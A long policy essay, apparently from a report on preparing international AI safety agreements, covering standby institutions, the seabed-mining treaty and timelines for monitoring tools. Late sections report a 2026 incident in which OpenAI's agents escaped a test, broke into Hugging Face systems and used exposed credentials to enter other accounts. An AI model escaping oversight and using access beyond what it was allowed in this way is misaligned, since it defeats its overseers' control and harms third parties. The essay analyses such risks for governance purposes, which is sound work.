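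In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre worked with private companies through informal contacts, but some hospital trusts shut down their own systems because central advice came too late. By that evening, an independent researcher had stopped the spread by buying a domain name. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. Wilkinson and colleagues credit the attack with improving Britain's arrangements, but it led to few international rules because no international body had jurisdiction or a prepared procedure.

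COVID-19 is cited as an example of standby arrangements failing. The World Health Organization declared an emergency in January 2020, but countries acted separately, competed for vaccines and argued about where the disease came from. The official death toll is more than 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19.2 million to 36.3 million.

These three cases are the basis for the finding that existing institutions help governments respond. Wilkinson and colleagues add that attempts to build such institutions from scratch after a crisis are likely to fail. COVID-19 complicates the finding about existing institutions. WHO had existed since 1948 and had an emergency committee and legally binding health regulations, but it could not make governments comply. It therefore matters whether an institution can act or only advise, which is a reason to worry about an incident channel that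 nobody has to answer.

The financial response had other advantages. The harm hit all the major economies, experts understood the cause, and a few officials had the authority to act. Three cases are too few to separate at least four possible explanations, so nobody can tell how much the existing institutions contributed. The harm from an AI crisis might not be shared, since a model that alarms one government could give another a military advantage.

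Studying only the arrangements that faced a crisis also leaves out those that were never used. Suppose governments create 50 standby arrangements, 10 of them face a crisis and 7 of those work. A study of the crises would report a success rate of 70 percent, although only 14 percent of all the arrangements were used successfully. The 40 unused arrangements may still have been worth creating, because some may have deterred a crisis, and insurance can be worth buying even if it rarely pays out. If each arrangement costs 1 unit, the whole set breaks even when each success saves a little over 7 units.

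Syria, Kigali, Article 43 and the Battlegroups are well known for their successes or failures, so they cannot show how often standby arrangements work when called on. To estimate that rate, a researcher would have to list every standby force, emergency fund and dormant protocol from a given period and find out what happened to each.

### Checking that an arrangement still works

The parties to an AI agreement can find these faults before a crisis by regularly testing whether the right people would answer, whether the money is available and how long activation takes.

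The agreement should list the offices that can activate each stage, with deputies for nights and holidays. Somebody can test the list by calling the duty number at three in the morning and timing how long it takes to reach a person with legal authority to approve activation, rather than an officer who can only pass on the message.

The director should have money for the first months that she can spend without a vote. A 100-person mission would need about $10.6 million for its first 90 days if it cost as much per employee as the test-ban commission. The parties should also settle who pays after that, because a country that expects to have to cover the costs has a reason to oppose activation.

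**Unannounced exercises.** Wilkinson and colleagues recommend scenario exercises, which help leaders practise decisions. But participants usually know the date and can renew expired passes or bring in their best staff. A surprise drill is more likely to reveal a locked server room or an inspector without a visa. A few successes are weak evidence that an arrangement is reliable, since one that works only 70 percent of the time would still pass four drills in a row about 24 percent of the time. Full drills are too disruptive to hold every week, but the parties can test phone lines, site passes and spare equipment weekly.

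At least one drill a year should replay a real incident, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026. If the arrangement would not have helped in any of the past year's incidents, the parties have prepared for the wrong mission.

The parties should measure activation time from the request for help, not from the governments' decision to give it. Otherwise they could report a time as short as the Battlegroups' ten days while leaving out the delay that matters, which is the time governments take to decide. They should record each step separately and report the slowest drill as well as the average.

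In the earlier example, a data center with 10,000 chips could complete a forbidden training run of 2 million chip-hours in a little over eight days. If the run began on the day of the request and inspectors took 22 days to arrive, as in Syria, it would finish nearly two weeks before they got there. The monitoring equipment would therefore have to be in the building already, or someone would need the authority to switch off the chips while the inspectors were on their way.

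## How building too early goes wrong

Monitoring equipment that is in the building when a crisis comes can still be the wrong equipment. Premature institutionalization means fixing rules or organisations before anyone knows enough about a technology, so that they later fit badly or block better ones. It can do harm in five ways:

- Drafters write rules for a technology that then changes or never arrives.
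- Members defend an obsolete design because their jobs, contracts or bargaining power depend on it.
- A weak body crowds out a stronger one, because governments can say that the subject is already in hand.
- An inspectorate gives false assurance when people relax because it exists, although it cannot detect the danger.
- The governments and companies present at the start capture the body and keep rules that burden latecomers.

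An easy amendment procedure lets members replace an outdated rule, but it does little good if the members whose votes are needed benefit from the old rule.

### Mining rules for an industry that did not arrive

Potato-sized lumps called nodules, rich in nickel, copper and cobalt, lie on parts of the deep ocean floor. According to *Dreams of Optimizing the Ocean* (Carboex, 2024), a mining test in 1970 started a rush, and several consortia invested hundreds of millions of dollars over the decade. Companies such as Lockheed and Kennecott Copper joined in. Some operations brought up tons of nodules, but none became a commercial mine, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. A 1977 forecast put full-scale production five to ten years away. *Marine mining and its potential implications for low- and middle-income countries* (Löf, Ericsson and Löf, 2022) lists it among several failed predictions and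 reports that commercial mining of the deep seabed had still not begun in 2022.

Governments negotiated as though seabed mining were about to begin. Part XI of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, finished in 1982, put the seabed beyond national waters under a new International Seabed Authority. Some of its rules were extremely detailed. Article 151, reproduced in IMOA's *Section 3. Development of Resources of the Area*, limited how much nickel could come from the sea, to protect developing countries that mined the same metals on land. Each year's ceiling was the growth in world nickel consumption over the five years before the first mine opened, plus 60 percent of the growth after that. Officials would estimate growth from a trend line through the latest 15 years of data, normally using at least 3 percent a year.

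Suppose the world used 1 million tonnes of nickel in the base year and consumption grew by 3 percent annually. The ceiling in the first year of mining would be about 180,000 tonnes. The treaty reserved 38,000 tonnes for the Enterprise, a mining company that the Authority would run, and limited each mine to 46,500. That would leave room for about three other mines of the maximum size.

President Reagan refused to sign the convention. He accepted most of it but objected to Part XI, which covers seabed mining, as Oxman (1994) explains in *The 1994 Agreement and the Convention*. Most other industrial countries signed but did not ratify. In July 1990 the UN Secretary-General opened informal talks to win them over. By then, commercial mining was no longer expected before the next century, according to the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI*. The talks took 15 meetings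 over four years. They became urgent in November 1993, when the sixtieth country ratified the convention, which meant that the old rules would take effect a year later. In July 1994 the General Assembly adopted a new agreement by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions.

| Subject | 1982 rules | 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Output | A ceiling on nickel | No ceiling; limits on subsidies |
| Technology | Miners must transfer theirs to the Enterprise and developing countries | Buyers use the open market; states help if that fails |
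| The Enterprise | Members pay for its first mine | No duty to pay; it starts with joint ventures |
| Fees | Detailed terms, including $1 million a year | The Authority sets them later, in line with mining on land |
| Changes to the system | Three-quarters of members can bind the rest | The special procedure no longer applies |

Governments that had already ratified the 1982 convention could have blocked the changes by insisting on the original terms, so the negotiators made the new agreement easy to accept. A country that had ratified the convention and then signed the new agreement under a simplified procedure became bound after 12 months unless it objected, according to the text in the Centre for International Law's *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994). Any country that later ratified the convention automatically accepted the new agreement too.

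Early drafting was only partly to blame. Many of the American objections in Oxman's account were about principle: compulsory transfer of technology, an assembly where every country had one vote, and payments that might reach national liberation movements. The United States would probably have raised them even if mining had started on schedule. The end of the Cold War and a worldwide turn towards markets also helped to produce the 1994 deal. Early drafting added false precision, because the negotiators fixed tonnages and fees for an industry whose costs nobody knew. In 1994, negotiators judged it neither necessary nor prudent to write new detailed rules on production limits, compensation or financial terms, and settled for principles to apply once mining was imminent.

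### The Authority today

The Authority now has 172 member states, along with the European Union and three other members. It adopted rules for exploration in 2000, 2010 and 2012 but is still negotiating the rules for commercial mining, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). Forty-six countries want a moratorium or a pause because so little is known about deep-sea life. Many companies with exploration contracts spend far less than they projected and blame the lack of commercial mining rules.

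The voting system makes agreement harder. The Authority's 36-member Council has to adopt mining rules by consensus, so one determined member can delay them. For most other important decisions, any three members of a four-country group can block the rest of the Council, and one of these groups is made up of big exporters of the same metals from mines on land. These vetoes made the 1994 deal acceptable, and they still protect the interests that were represented in the negotiations.

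The 1994 negotiators foresaw that the rules might stall. If a country whose company wants to mine asks the Council to finish the rules, the Council has two years to do so. If it misses that deadline, it must still consider the company's application. Nauru used this provision in 2021, and the deadline passed in July 2023 with the rules unfinished.

The United States signed the 1994 agreement but never joined. In July 2026 Italy won a Council seat on the understanding that it would give up the seat if the United States became a member. But the United States has been moving away from membership since April 2025, when an executive order told officials to speed up mining licences for international waters under an American law of 1980. Officials have since certified an exploration application from The Metals Company, and conservation groups are challenging the certification in court, according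 to *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) by the Center for Biological Diversity, one of the plaintiffs. The company expects a decision on its exploration licence and mining permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

### What was wasted and what proved useful

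The nickel ceiling, the compulsory technology transfers and the million-dollar fee never applied to a working mine. Negotiating them wasted effort, but the greater loss was that for 12 years objections to Part XI kept most industrial countries out of a convention they otherwise largely liked. Similarly, one over-detailed annex on future chips in an AI treaty could hold up an incident channel that everyone wanted.

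The old rules also left the treaty text confusing. The International Seabed Authority's *Consolidation of Part XI of the Convention and the Implementation Agreement* (2025) prints the cancelled provisions in italics after the articles they belonged to. Some surviving provisions still refer to cancelled ones, and readers have to work out for themselves what those references now mean.

Other parts of the 1982 design lasted. No country may claim the deep seabed, and the 1994 agreement reaffirmed that it is the common heritage of mankind. Mexico accepted that Part XI had to fit new circumstances but insisted in the General Assembly that this did not reopen the convention's established principles, according to the United Nations record. Companies that explore must also study the environment, so the Authority has been collecting environmental data before anyone mines.

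The convention's special court for seabed disputes was ready when two companies asked it, at the end of May 2026, to halt an inquiry into whether they were keeping to their contracts. On 18 July it ordered the Authority to explain its procedures and both sides to avoid making the dispute worse. Neither the court nor the ban on territorial claims depended on when mining would start or what nickel would cost.

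### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in England, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can change its course easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, companies and users depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

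The dilemma applies to institutions built early as well as to technologies, because both become harder to change over time. If a government waits, the AI industry may settle into habits the government cannot change, but if it acts early, its own inspectorate may do the same.

One reply is to make early decisions easy to correct, as Collingridge also advised. Suppose governments are choosing when to set a format for data-center records. The longer they wait, the less likely they are to choose badly, but the more it costs to move companies off the formats they have since adopted. In this invented example, the last two columns show the cost of adoption plus the expected cost of correcting a mistake.

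| When governments fix the format | Chance it is wrong | Cost of adoption | Total if a correction costs 12 | Total if a correction costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| In two years | 20% | 4 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| In four years | 5% | 10 | 10.6 | 10.2 |

Governments should wait two years if a correction costs more than 10, and act now if it costs less, despite a 50% chance of choosing the wrong format. Making the format easier to revise can therefore matter more than knowing which format is best.

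Another reply is that waiting does not by itself teach anyone what works. The seismologists who prepared for the test-ban treaty learned what worked by exchanging real data for years. An institution that runs trials can reduce the ignorance that makes early action risky, provided it has not already committed to an answer.

Both replies assume that members will correct a mistake once they see it. In the seabed case they did, but only after 12 years, when the old rules were about to take effect.

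### One central body or several

A design mistake matters more in a central organisation, because it affects everything the organisation covers. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) examined this risk in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, using the history of trade, environmental and other treaties. They argue that central bodies are slow to create. Nineteen countries took eight months to agree on a 26 percent tariff cut in 1947. The trade talks that began in 1986 took 91 months to agree on a 38 percent cut among 125 countries. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the number of countries, since the later talks also covered services and patents and created the World Trade Organization (WTO).

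Central bodies can also be brittle, because the features that make an organisation stable may prevent it from reacting to a problem outside its original mission. Lobbyists need to influence only one body, and a public failure can discredit better proposals that come later. Cihon and colleagues warn that a central body that survives without being effective "may become a blockade against better efforts". They consider a badly designed central body worse than several uncoordinated ones.

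But they also make a case for centralising. A strong body has influence beyond its own subject. For example, drafters of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with WTO rules. Scattered bodies can work against each other, as when the Montreal Protocol encouraged the use of refrigerants that warm the climate. Poorer countries and civil society groups struggle to pay to attend meetings in many places. Scattered bodies sometimes merge into a coherent system, as regional and sectoral trade agreements did in the WTO, but that took decades.

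Having several bodies does not prevent capture either, because powerful governments can afford to attend every meeting and can move an issue to whichever forum suits them. Developed countries moved intellectual property away from a UN trade body that favoured poorer countries and eventually into the WTO.

Cihon and colleagues conclude that the details of design matter more than the degree of centralisation, though their examples show only what can happen, not how often. For coordinating AI, their argument supports a central body with a narrow job. The United States and China need one shared list of approved devices, since two conflicting lists would restart the disputes the list was meant to end. The organisation that keeps this list does not also need to handle copyright, jobs and autonomous weapons.

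### Three AI institutions that could age badly

**A fixed compute threshold.** Training compute is already a poor guide to danger, and the nickel ceiling shows why adjusting the number automatically may not be enough. Officials could have recalculated the ceiling every year, but doing so would not have revealed that the mines were not coming. A compute threshold that a formula lowered each year would look just as current, and the public might assume that anything below it was safe. Large developers might also defend it if they had already paid to comply and the rule burdened newcomers.

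The early sign of failure is a dangerous model below the threshold, and officials will find one only if they test models there. If 5 percent of the models below the threshold are dangerous, a random sample of 40 each quarter has an 87 percent chance of including at least one dangerous model.

**An inspectorate built around one chip design.** Suppose every data center uses chips of one design that sign reports, and governments train their inspectors to read those reports. Total computing power then doubles each year, and half of the new capacity uses other designs. After one year the inspectors can check 50 percent more computing power, but their share of the total has fallen to 75 percent. After two years it is 62.5 percent. Attempts to change the system would meet resistance, because the inspectors have skills to protect, the chip's maker has sales to protect, and hosts that installed the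 approved chips will not want to pay for new equipment.

Governments should therefore track the share of declared computing power that inspectors can check rather than the number of inspections. The founding text could require the inspectorate to add another inspection method whenever that share falls below, say, 80 percent.

**A forum with no access rights.** A group of officials who meet twice a year to discuss AI safety can become a substitute for inspections. One warning sign is that a year passes in which no member tells the forum anything that was not already public. Another is that a government cites the forum as a reason to oppose something stronger.

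A forum can survive without access. The test-ban seismologists had no access either, but they had a system to design and trials to run. A forum on AI should likewise have a task that it can visibly fail, such as completing a joint test by a certain date.

### What the remedies cost

Cihon and colleagues list sunset clauses, periodic renegotiation and modular expansion among the ways to keep an institution adaptable. Each has drawbacks, and the seabed case illustrates some of them.

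An expiry date forces members to decide whether a body is still worth having, but it can also end a useful one. A US law protecting companies that shared information about cyberattacks lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 because Congress did not renew it before a government shutdown. How often useful bodies are lost this way depends on the default. Suppose two governments vote independently on whether to close a body, and each votes to close a useful one 10 percent of the time and a useless one 60 percent of the time.

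| Rule at the expiry date | Chance of closing a useful body | Chance of closing a useless body |
|---|---|---|
| It ends unless both governments renew it | 19% | 84% |
| It continues unless both governments close it | 1% | 36% |

Under the stricter rule, a body that stayed useful would have only a 53 percent chance of surviving three renewals. Good staff might leave before each vote, and either government could demand a concession in exchange for its consent. A sensible compromise is to let technical rules expire while the laboratory, staff and records continue. The agreement must then specify what applies if the members cannot agree on a new rule. If an expired training limit were not replaced, the country that wanted to train larger models would have a strong incentive to delay the negotiations.

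Scheduled reviews are gentler, but members can ignore them. The seabed convention calls for a general review every five years from its entry into force in 1994, which would have made six by the end of 2024. In July 2025 members were still postponing what they count as the second, because some wanted to finish the mining rules first. The 1982 text also provided for a larger review conference 15 years after commercial mining began. Mining never began, so members would have waited indefinitely for the conference that was supposed to fix the rules. Reviews should therefore happen on fixed dates, and someone outside the body should have the right to start one. Even a well-run review can reopen settled bargains, and companies may delay buying equipment until they know the result.

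A staged mandate gives a body new powers as the need for them appears. The 1994 agreement took this approach, which it called "evolutionary". The Authority's existing staff and committees did the work of the Enterprise and of an economic planning commission until mining came closer. That saved money for three decades, but neither body was fully working by July 2026, when an American mining permit was already under consideration. An AI agreement could reduce the risk of such a delay by starting each stage at a measurable point, such as when the first monitoring device passes its tests, without new negotiations.

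Competing pilots protect against choosing one bad design, but they divide a small supply of skilled engineers. Each pilot also gains supporters who want it to continue, and a government that dislikes inspections can back the weakest one. The teams should face the same tests and know in advance when the losing pilot will close.

Exit rules let a party leave an arrangement that no longer works. If leaving is easy, a government can threaten to go whenever inspectors find something, but if it is too hard, cautious governments will not join. The 1994 agreement let countries apply the new rules provisionally, as a kind of trial membership, until November 1998 at the latest. A country that then left without joining lost any exploration contract it had sponsored, so it could not keep the benefits after dropping the duties. An AI agreement could go further and let a party leave a single annex while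 staying in the rest, provided it gave up whatever it had received in return for accepting that annex.

The remedies also interfere with each other. A body that faces an expiry vote, a review and a rival pilot in the same year will spend much of that year defending itself. The method described earlier for ranking institutions helps, because an institution that governments could largely reuse if its tools never matured needs fewer safeguards than an expensive one built for a single tool.

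### Practice hardens too

A government that waits to avoid premature rules lets someone else decide. Cihon and colleagues note that when rules come slowly, some actors can take advantage by establishing their own practices first. The Seabed Authority, which had rules too early in 1982, now faces this problem because its mining code is late in 2026. Its Secretary-General has pressed members to finish the code by the end of the year, and completing it would make the American route less attractive to companies, according to Eco-Business' *Deep-sea mining rules stall despite mounting urgency*. Many issues were still unresolved in July. A veteran delegate told Earth Negotiations Bulletin that commercial mining without agreed rules "can no longer be ruled out". If that happens, the first company's methods could become the standard that later rules have to accommodate.

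AI companies are likewise choosing record formats, laying out server rooms and promising customers confidentiality without knowing what a future agreement will require. If computing power doubles each year and governments wait two years to set rules, companies will have installed three-quarters of their capacity during the wait. Governments could limit the damage without a detailed treaty by asking for a little spare rack space and an accessible cable route in new buildings. These would suit many kinds of device and cost little even if none were ever installed. The negotiators of 1994 took four years to remove rules that had never governed a working mine. Governments that wait to regulate data centers would have to change buildings already full of machines and serving customers, and overcome the objections of owners who had paid for them.

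## Whether preparation can outpace unilateral misuse

Preparation closes the adoption gap only if the delay that remains once the tool works is shorter than the time until someone could do serious harm with AI. The tool also has to affect the actor who would do that harm. Spare rack space in every American and Chinese data center would not slow a criminal who runs a downloaded model on rented computers.

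### An illustrative timeline

Suppose serious misuse becomes possible 12 months after a monitoring tool works. Exposure is the number of months in which misuse is possible but the tool is not yet in service. The durations below are invented.

| Step | Unprepared | Prepared | Prepared, with hardware already installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation, or activation of a standby agreement | 24 months | 3 | 3 |
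| Legal authority | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment approval | 18 | 6 | 6 |
| Installation | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Total | 66 | 21 | 9 |
| Exposure | 54 | 9 | None, with 3 months to spare |

The last column assumes that hosts have fitted enclosures, cable taps and standard recorders before the device is finished, and that the final approval covers mainly the software. If the tool needed different hardware, the 12 months would be needed again.

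A government may also refuse to honour the agreement. If the chance of refusal is 50%, and a refusal sends both sides back to the unprepared path, the expected exposure of the 21-month plan is 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 54 = 31.5 months. Installing the hardware early lowers this only to 27 months.

The chance that exposure leads to a disaster depends on how long it lasts and how high the monthly risk is. At a risk of 1 percent a month, the chance of at least one disaster would be 42 percent over 54 months and about 9 percent over nine months. With the even chance of refusal, it would be 25 percent. At 10 percent a month, the chance would be 61 percent over just nine months, so a plan that leaves a short exposure is good enough only if the monthly risk is low.

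### What the arms-control record suggests

The illustration allows two years for negotiation, which is optimistic. *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries* (Guest, 2023) forecasts how long the United States and China would need to agree on rules for training runs. The forecast starts from the average negotiating time in five groups of past agreements.

| Past agreements | Average time | Weight |
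|---|---|---|
| US agreements with the Soviet Union or Russia on strategic nuclear weapons | 3.4 years | 10% |
| First agreements to cover a category of nuclear weapons | 3.9 | 20% |
| Safeguards agreements between richer countries and the International Atomic Energy Agency | 9.4 | 20% |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 2.9 | 20% |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 3.2 | 30% |

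The weighted average is 4.5 years. Guest lowered it to about four, mainly because he expects fear of a catastrophe to speed up negotiations, and gives a 90 percent range of two to eight years. He counts from when leaders and the public become alarmed about extreme risks from AI. He adds that leaders might delay on purpose until they know which safety measures work best.

These averages cover only agreements that governments concluded, not talks that failed. Some agreements also appear in more than one group, which makes the evidence look more consistent than it is. With Guest's four years instead of two, the unprepared path takes 90 months and exposure rises from 54 to 78 months.

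Guest is more hopeful about the next step, giving a 70 percent chance that the agreement would be in force, or that the parties would mostly follow it informally, within six months of signing. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) records slower cases. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the START I nuclear weapons treaty in mid-1991, but it did not take effect until late 1994, and its successor, START II, never took effect.

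The next table varies one input at a time and keeps the others at their illustrative values. The ranges for approval and installation come from cases and estimates described earlier, such as the 18-month review feared during the Trilateral Initiative and the three years that Open Skies members spent on rules for digital cameras.

| Input | Range | Exposure if unprepared | Exposure if prepared |
|---|---|---|---|
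| Negotiation | 24 to 96 months | 54 to 126 | 9 |
| Legal authority | 6 to 40 months | 48 to 82 | 9 |
| Equipment approval | 18 to 36 months from scratch; 3 to 18 for a final check | 54 to 72 | 6 to 21 |
| Installation | 3 to 36 months | 45 to 78 | 0 to 33 |
| Chance of refusal | 0 to 100 percent | 54 | 9 to 54 |

The length of the negotiation affects expected exposure most when governments haven't prepared, but once they have, the chance of refusal matters more. This is because a refusal means they have to negotiate again. Under the illustrative figures, lowering that chance from 50 to 40 percent cuts expected exposure by 4.5 months, as much as installing all the hardware in advance. If a new negotiation takes four years, the same reduction cuts it by 6.9 months. Governments with limited money might therefore do better to spend it on keeping the other side committed, such as through compensation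 for closed data centers, than on early installation.

Nobody has good data on how often countries refuse proposed agreements. Guest looked hard for such figures and found none. Recent history suggests that assuming an even chance of refusal is not too pessimistic. In November 2023, the United States and China held their first official talks on nuclear arms control in years, but China then rejected a follow-up meeting. Russia turned down a similar American proposal the next month. Countries can also stop cooperating after years of compliance. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, and stopped taking part in inspections. For AI, the United States could easily be the reluctant party. Leicht's *The Early Death of International AI Governance* attributes American reluctance to how little Washington needs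 from other countries, since it could regulate most of what it cares about through its own institutions.

The fallback may also never lead to adoption. Guest puts the chance that the United States and China would negotiate seriously at only about 40 percent, even if leaders and the public in both countries were alarmed and advocates pushed hard. Over the ten years after the tool works, a fallback that never leads to adoption leaves 108 months of exposure. If Guest's figure applies after a refusal, the fallback averages about 86 months of exposure, and the 21-month plan with an even chance of refusal averages about 48.

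### Preparation needs a head start

The 21-month plan assumes that the parties have finished negotiating and legislating by the time the tool works. Those steps take 36 months in the illustration, or 60 with Guest's figure of four years. If a suitable tool is two years away and governments start today, they will still have 12 or 36 months of negotiating and legislating left when it arrives.

| | Two-year negotiation | Four-year negotiation |
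|---|---|---|
| Unprepared: total delay after the tool works | 66 months | 90 |
| Preparation starts two years before the tool works | 33 | 57 |
| Preparation finished before the tool works | 21 | 21 |

Starting two years ahead saves 33 months in either case. Most of that is the head start itself, and the rest comes from writing the equipment tests during negotiations. But serious misuse in month 12 would still come 21 months too early in one case and 45 in the other. To narrow that gap, the parties would have to sign a more limited agreement sooner. Guest thinks a less formal agreement could serve as a stopgap until a treaty was in place, though governments would still need a statute to install equipment in private buildings.

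### Harm and timing in 2026

In June 2026, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI would transform cyberattacks and defences, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". On 3 November, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the weaknesses AI was uncovering. Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The rise therefore began about three months after the warning, and the agency announced it more than two months after that.

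The attacks have affected organisations in several sectors, reportedly including the European Commission. The attackers use cheap open models or buy access from illegal resellers. The NCSC says that AI makes attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper, but that the weaknesses are not new and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. It expects the threat to grow, and considers it "highly likely" that AI-powered malware will be used in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028.

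OpenAI's escaped agents, the loss-of-control case, did little direct damage. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* dates the compromise of parts of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the compromise, and told Hugging Face the next day. The Record reported that the agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, and that there was no sign they had tampered with public models. OpenAI (2026) later added that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services.

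The facts took weeks to establish. On 29 July, Fortune (2026) still described the details as coming in "piecemeal". METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation in late August, about six weeks after the break-in. Three months, as in the illustration, would have been long enough to decide, based on the evidence, whether to activate an agreement, but too slow to interrupt an intrusion that lasted days.

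In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the episode a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Amodei accepts that the economic damage was minimal, but thinks the botnet he fears could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. His estimate of 6 to 12 months from September puts the botnet between March and September 2027. This is one executive's worry rather than a measurement, but the autumn's attacks also came within months of a warning.

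### Whether the tool would affect the actor

Monitoring that holds two governments to a limit on training would have done little about either event, because the criminals were using finished models and OpenAI's agents escaped during a test of existing models.

| Who causes the harm | Effect of monitoring declared data centers | What would help more |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal with a downloaded model | Almost none | Better security; limits on releasing future models |
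| A criminal with illegally resold access | Little | Checks by AI companies on their customers |
| A company that loses control of its agents | Some, if the rules cover internal testing | Embedded evaluators; compulsory incident reports |
| A member state that breaks a training limit at a declared site | Large | More frequent checks |
| A state outside the agreement, or a hidden site | None directly | Chip controls; intelligence |

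The timing calculation therefore needs a separate misuse date for each row. That date has already passed for the criminals. For a state that secretly trains a forbidden model, it depends on when such a model becomes dangerous enough to be worth the risk of being caught, so a prepared agreement could still arrive in time.

### If misuse has already started

Preparation can reduce exposure to misuse even when attackers are ahead. In the illustration, completed preparation brings the tool into service 45 months sooner. Exposure is reduced for all 45 months if misuse becomes possible before month 21, even if the tool does not work yet. The benefit shrinks if misuse becomes possible later than that, and disappears if it becomes possible after month 66.

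But the objection is right about the next year. No suitable device works today, and even if one did, the nine-month plan would not put it into service until September 2027, at the end of the period Amodei worries about. Governments that take his date seriously have to rely on measures that need no new tool, such as the incident channel, evaluators inside companies and basic inspections.

Countering ordinary cybercrime also requires defences that one country can deploy alone, such as the national network of defensive AI agents that Britain is building.

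### Countries and models outside the agreement

An agreement binds only its members. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, but India, Israel and Pakistan never joined and acquired nuclear weapons, and North Korea left in 2003. But Argentina, Brazil and South Africa abandoned weapons programmes and joined. Four exceptions among nearly 200 countries may count as a success with nuclear weapons, but might not with AI if a single model could do worldwide harm. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* treats even one superintelligence built by a non-member as a grave danger, and would deny non-members the chips that could produce it.

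An open model can't be recalled once people have downloaded it, so an agreement could only affect later models, and only if it covered their developers. Open models trail closed ones by some months, so members that stopped a closed model from gaining a dangerous ability could also delay the open version, provided the open developers depended on following the leaders. A US-China agreement would cover DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights, but not developers in other countries, which might reach the same ability independently.

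### Whether preparing changes how people behave

A government could use preparation, like a weak forum, as an excuse to put off inspections that could have started at once. An easy check is whether it is also taking steps that need no device, such as training inspectors and requiring companies to report incidents. If it has signed a standby agreement but done neither, the critics are probably right that it is using preparation as an excuse for delay.

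Preparation could also speed up the race. Developers who expect limits may hurry to finish a powerful model before the trigger, and governments may take more risks because they expect an agreement to protect them later. Suppose this brings serious misuse forward by three months. The 21-month plan then has 12 months of exposure if both sides honour it and 57 if one refuses. Its expected exposure is still below the original 54 months unless the chance of refusal is above about 93 percent. With an even chance of refusal, racing would have to bring misuse forward by 22.5 months to cancel the plan's benefit.

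The plan with hardware already installed is more fragile, because a three-month acceleration uses up its whole margin. Drafters can weaken the incentive to rush by making the limits apply to models already in training when the agreement takes effect, so that a developer gains nothing by starting a run early.

### If AI makes negotiation faster

Perhaps nobody needs to prepare, because AI will soon do the drafting and bargaining. Negotiators often run short of time, especially with many parties, and Forethought suggests that AI could search many possible agreements and examine what different coalitions would think of each. If this halved the negotiation time in the illustration, the unprepared path would take 54 months and exposure would fall to 42 months.

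Even an instant negotiation would leave 30 months of exposure, because legislation, approval and installation would still take 42 months. AI could also speed up parts of these steps, for example by drafting a statute or attacking a device's software during testing. It is less likely to shorten a legislature's debate over whether to admit Chinese equipment, or a security service's wait for the results of its own tests. The same progress in AI would probably also make misuse happen sooner. If AI shortened the negotiation and the time until misuse by a year each, exposure would still be 54 months.

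Faster negotiation would also help preparation. If a tool were two years away and negotiations would normally take two years, shortening them by 12 months would let governments finish the early work just as the tool arrived.

### Starting with fewer countries

A smaller group can begin sooner. In the earlier example, an arrangement inside one country needs four approvals instead of eight, which raises the chance of getting them all within a year from 43 percent to 66 percent. Leicht notes that most frontier models come from the United States, which also controls a major part of the supply chain for AI computing. A few countries could therefore restrain most projects that need very large amounts of computing power. The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose fits this approach, since its oversight starts only above a compute threshold.

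A partial coalition would not have to exclude China for long. Guest thinks the most promising route is probably an informal agreement between the United States and its allies, followed by a treaty with China. He expects China to want countries such as Britain included, because they could build advanced AI too. If the allies proved hard to coordinate, he expects direct talks between the United States and China would work better.

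The coalition's control over computing would weaken as training became more efficient. Suppose a dangerous model needs 100 times as much computing as any outsider can gather. At the two rates given earlier, outsiders could train it after two years if efficiency improved tenfold a year, or after a little over four if it improved threefold. They could do so sooner if they acquired more chips, and they would be harder to notice if they could spread training across many small sites, as Harack and colleagues assume.

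In the illustration, prepared adoption takes 21 months and unprepared adoption takes 66, so two to four years is long enough for the first but not the second. A coalition that starts limiting large training runs before the wider agreement is ready could cover the delay if the other countries have already prepared. If they begin negotiating only once the tool works, outsiders may be able to train the dangerous model before the agreement applies to them.
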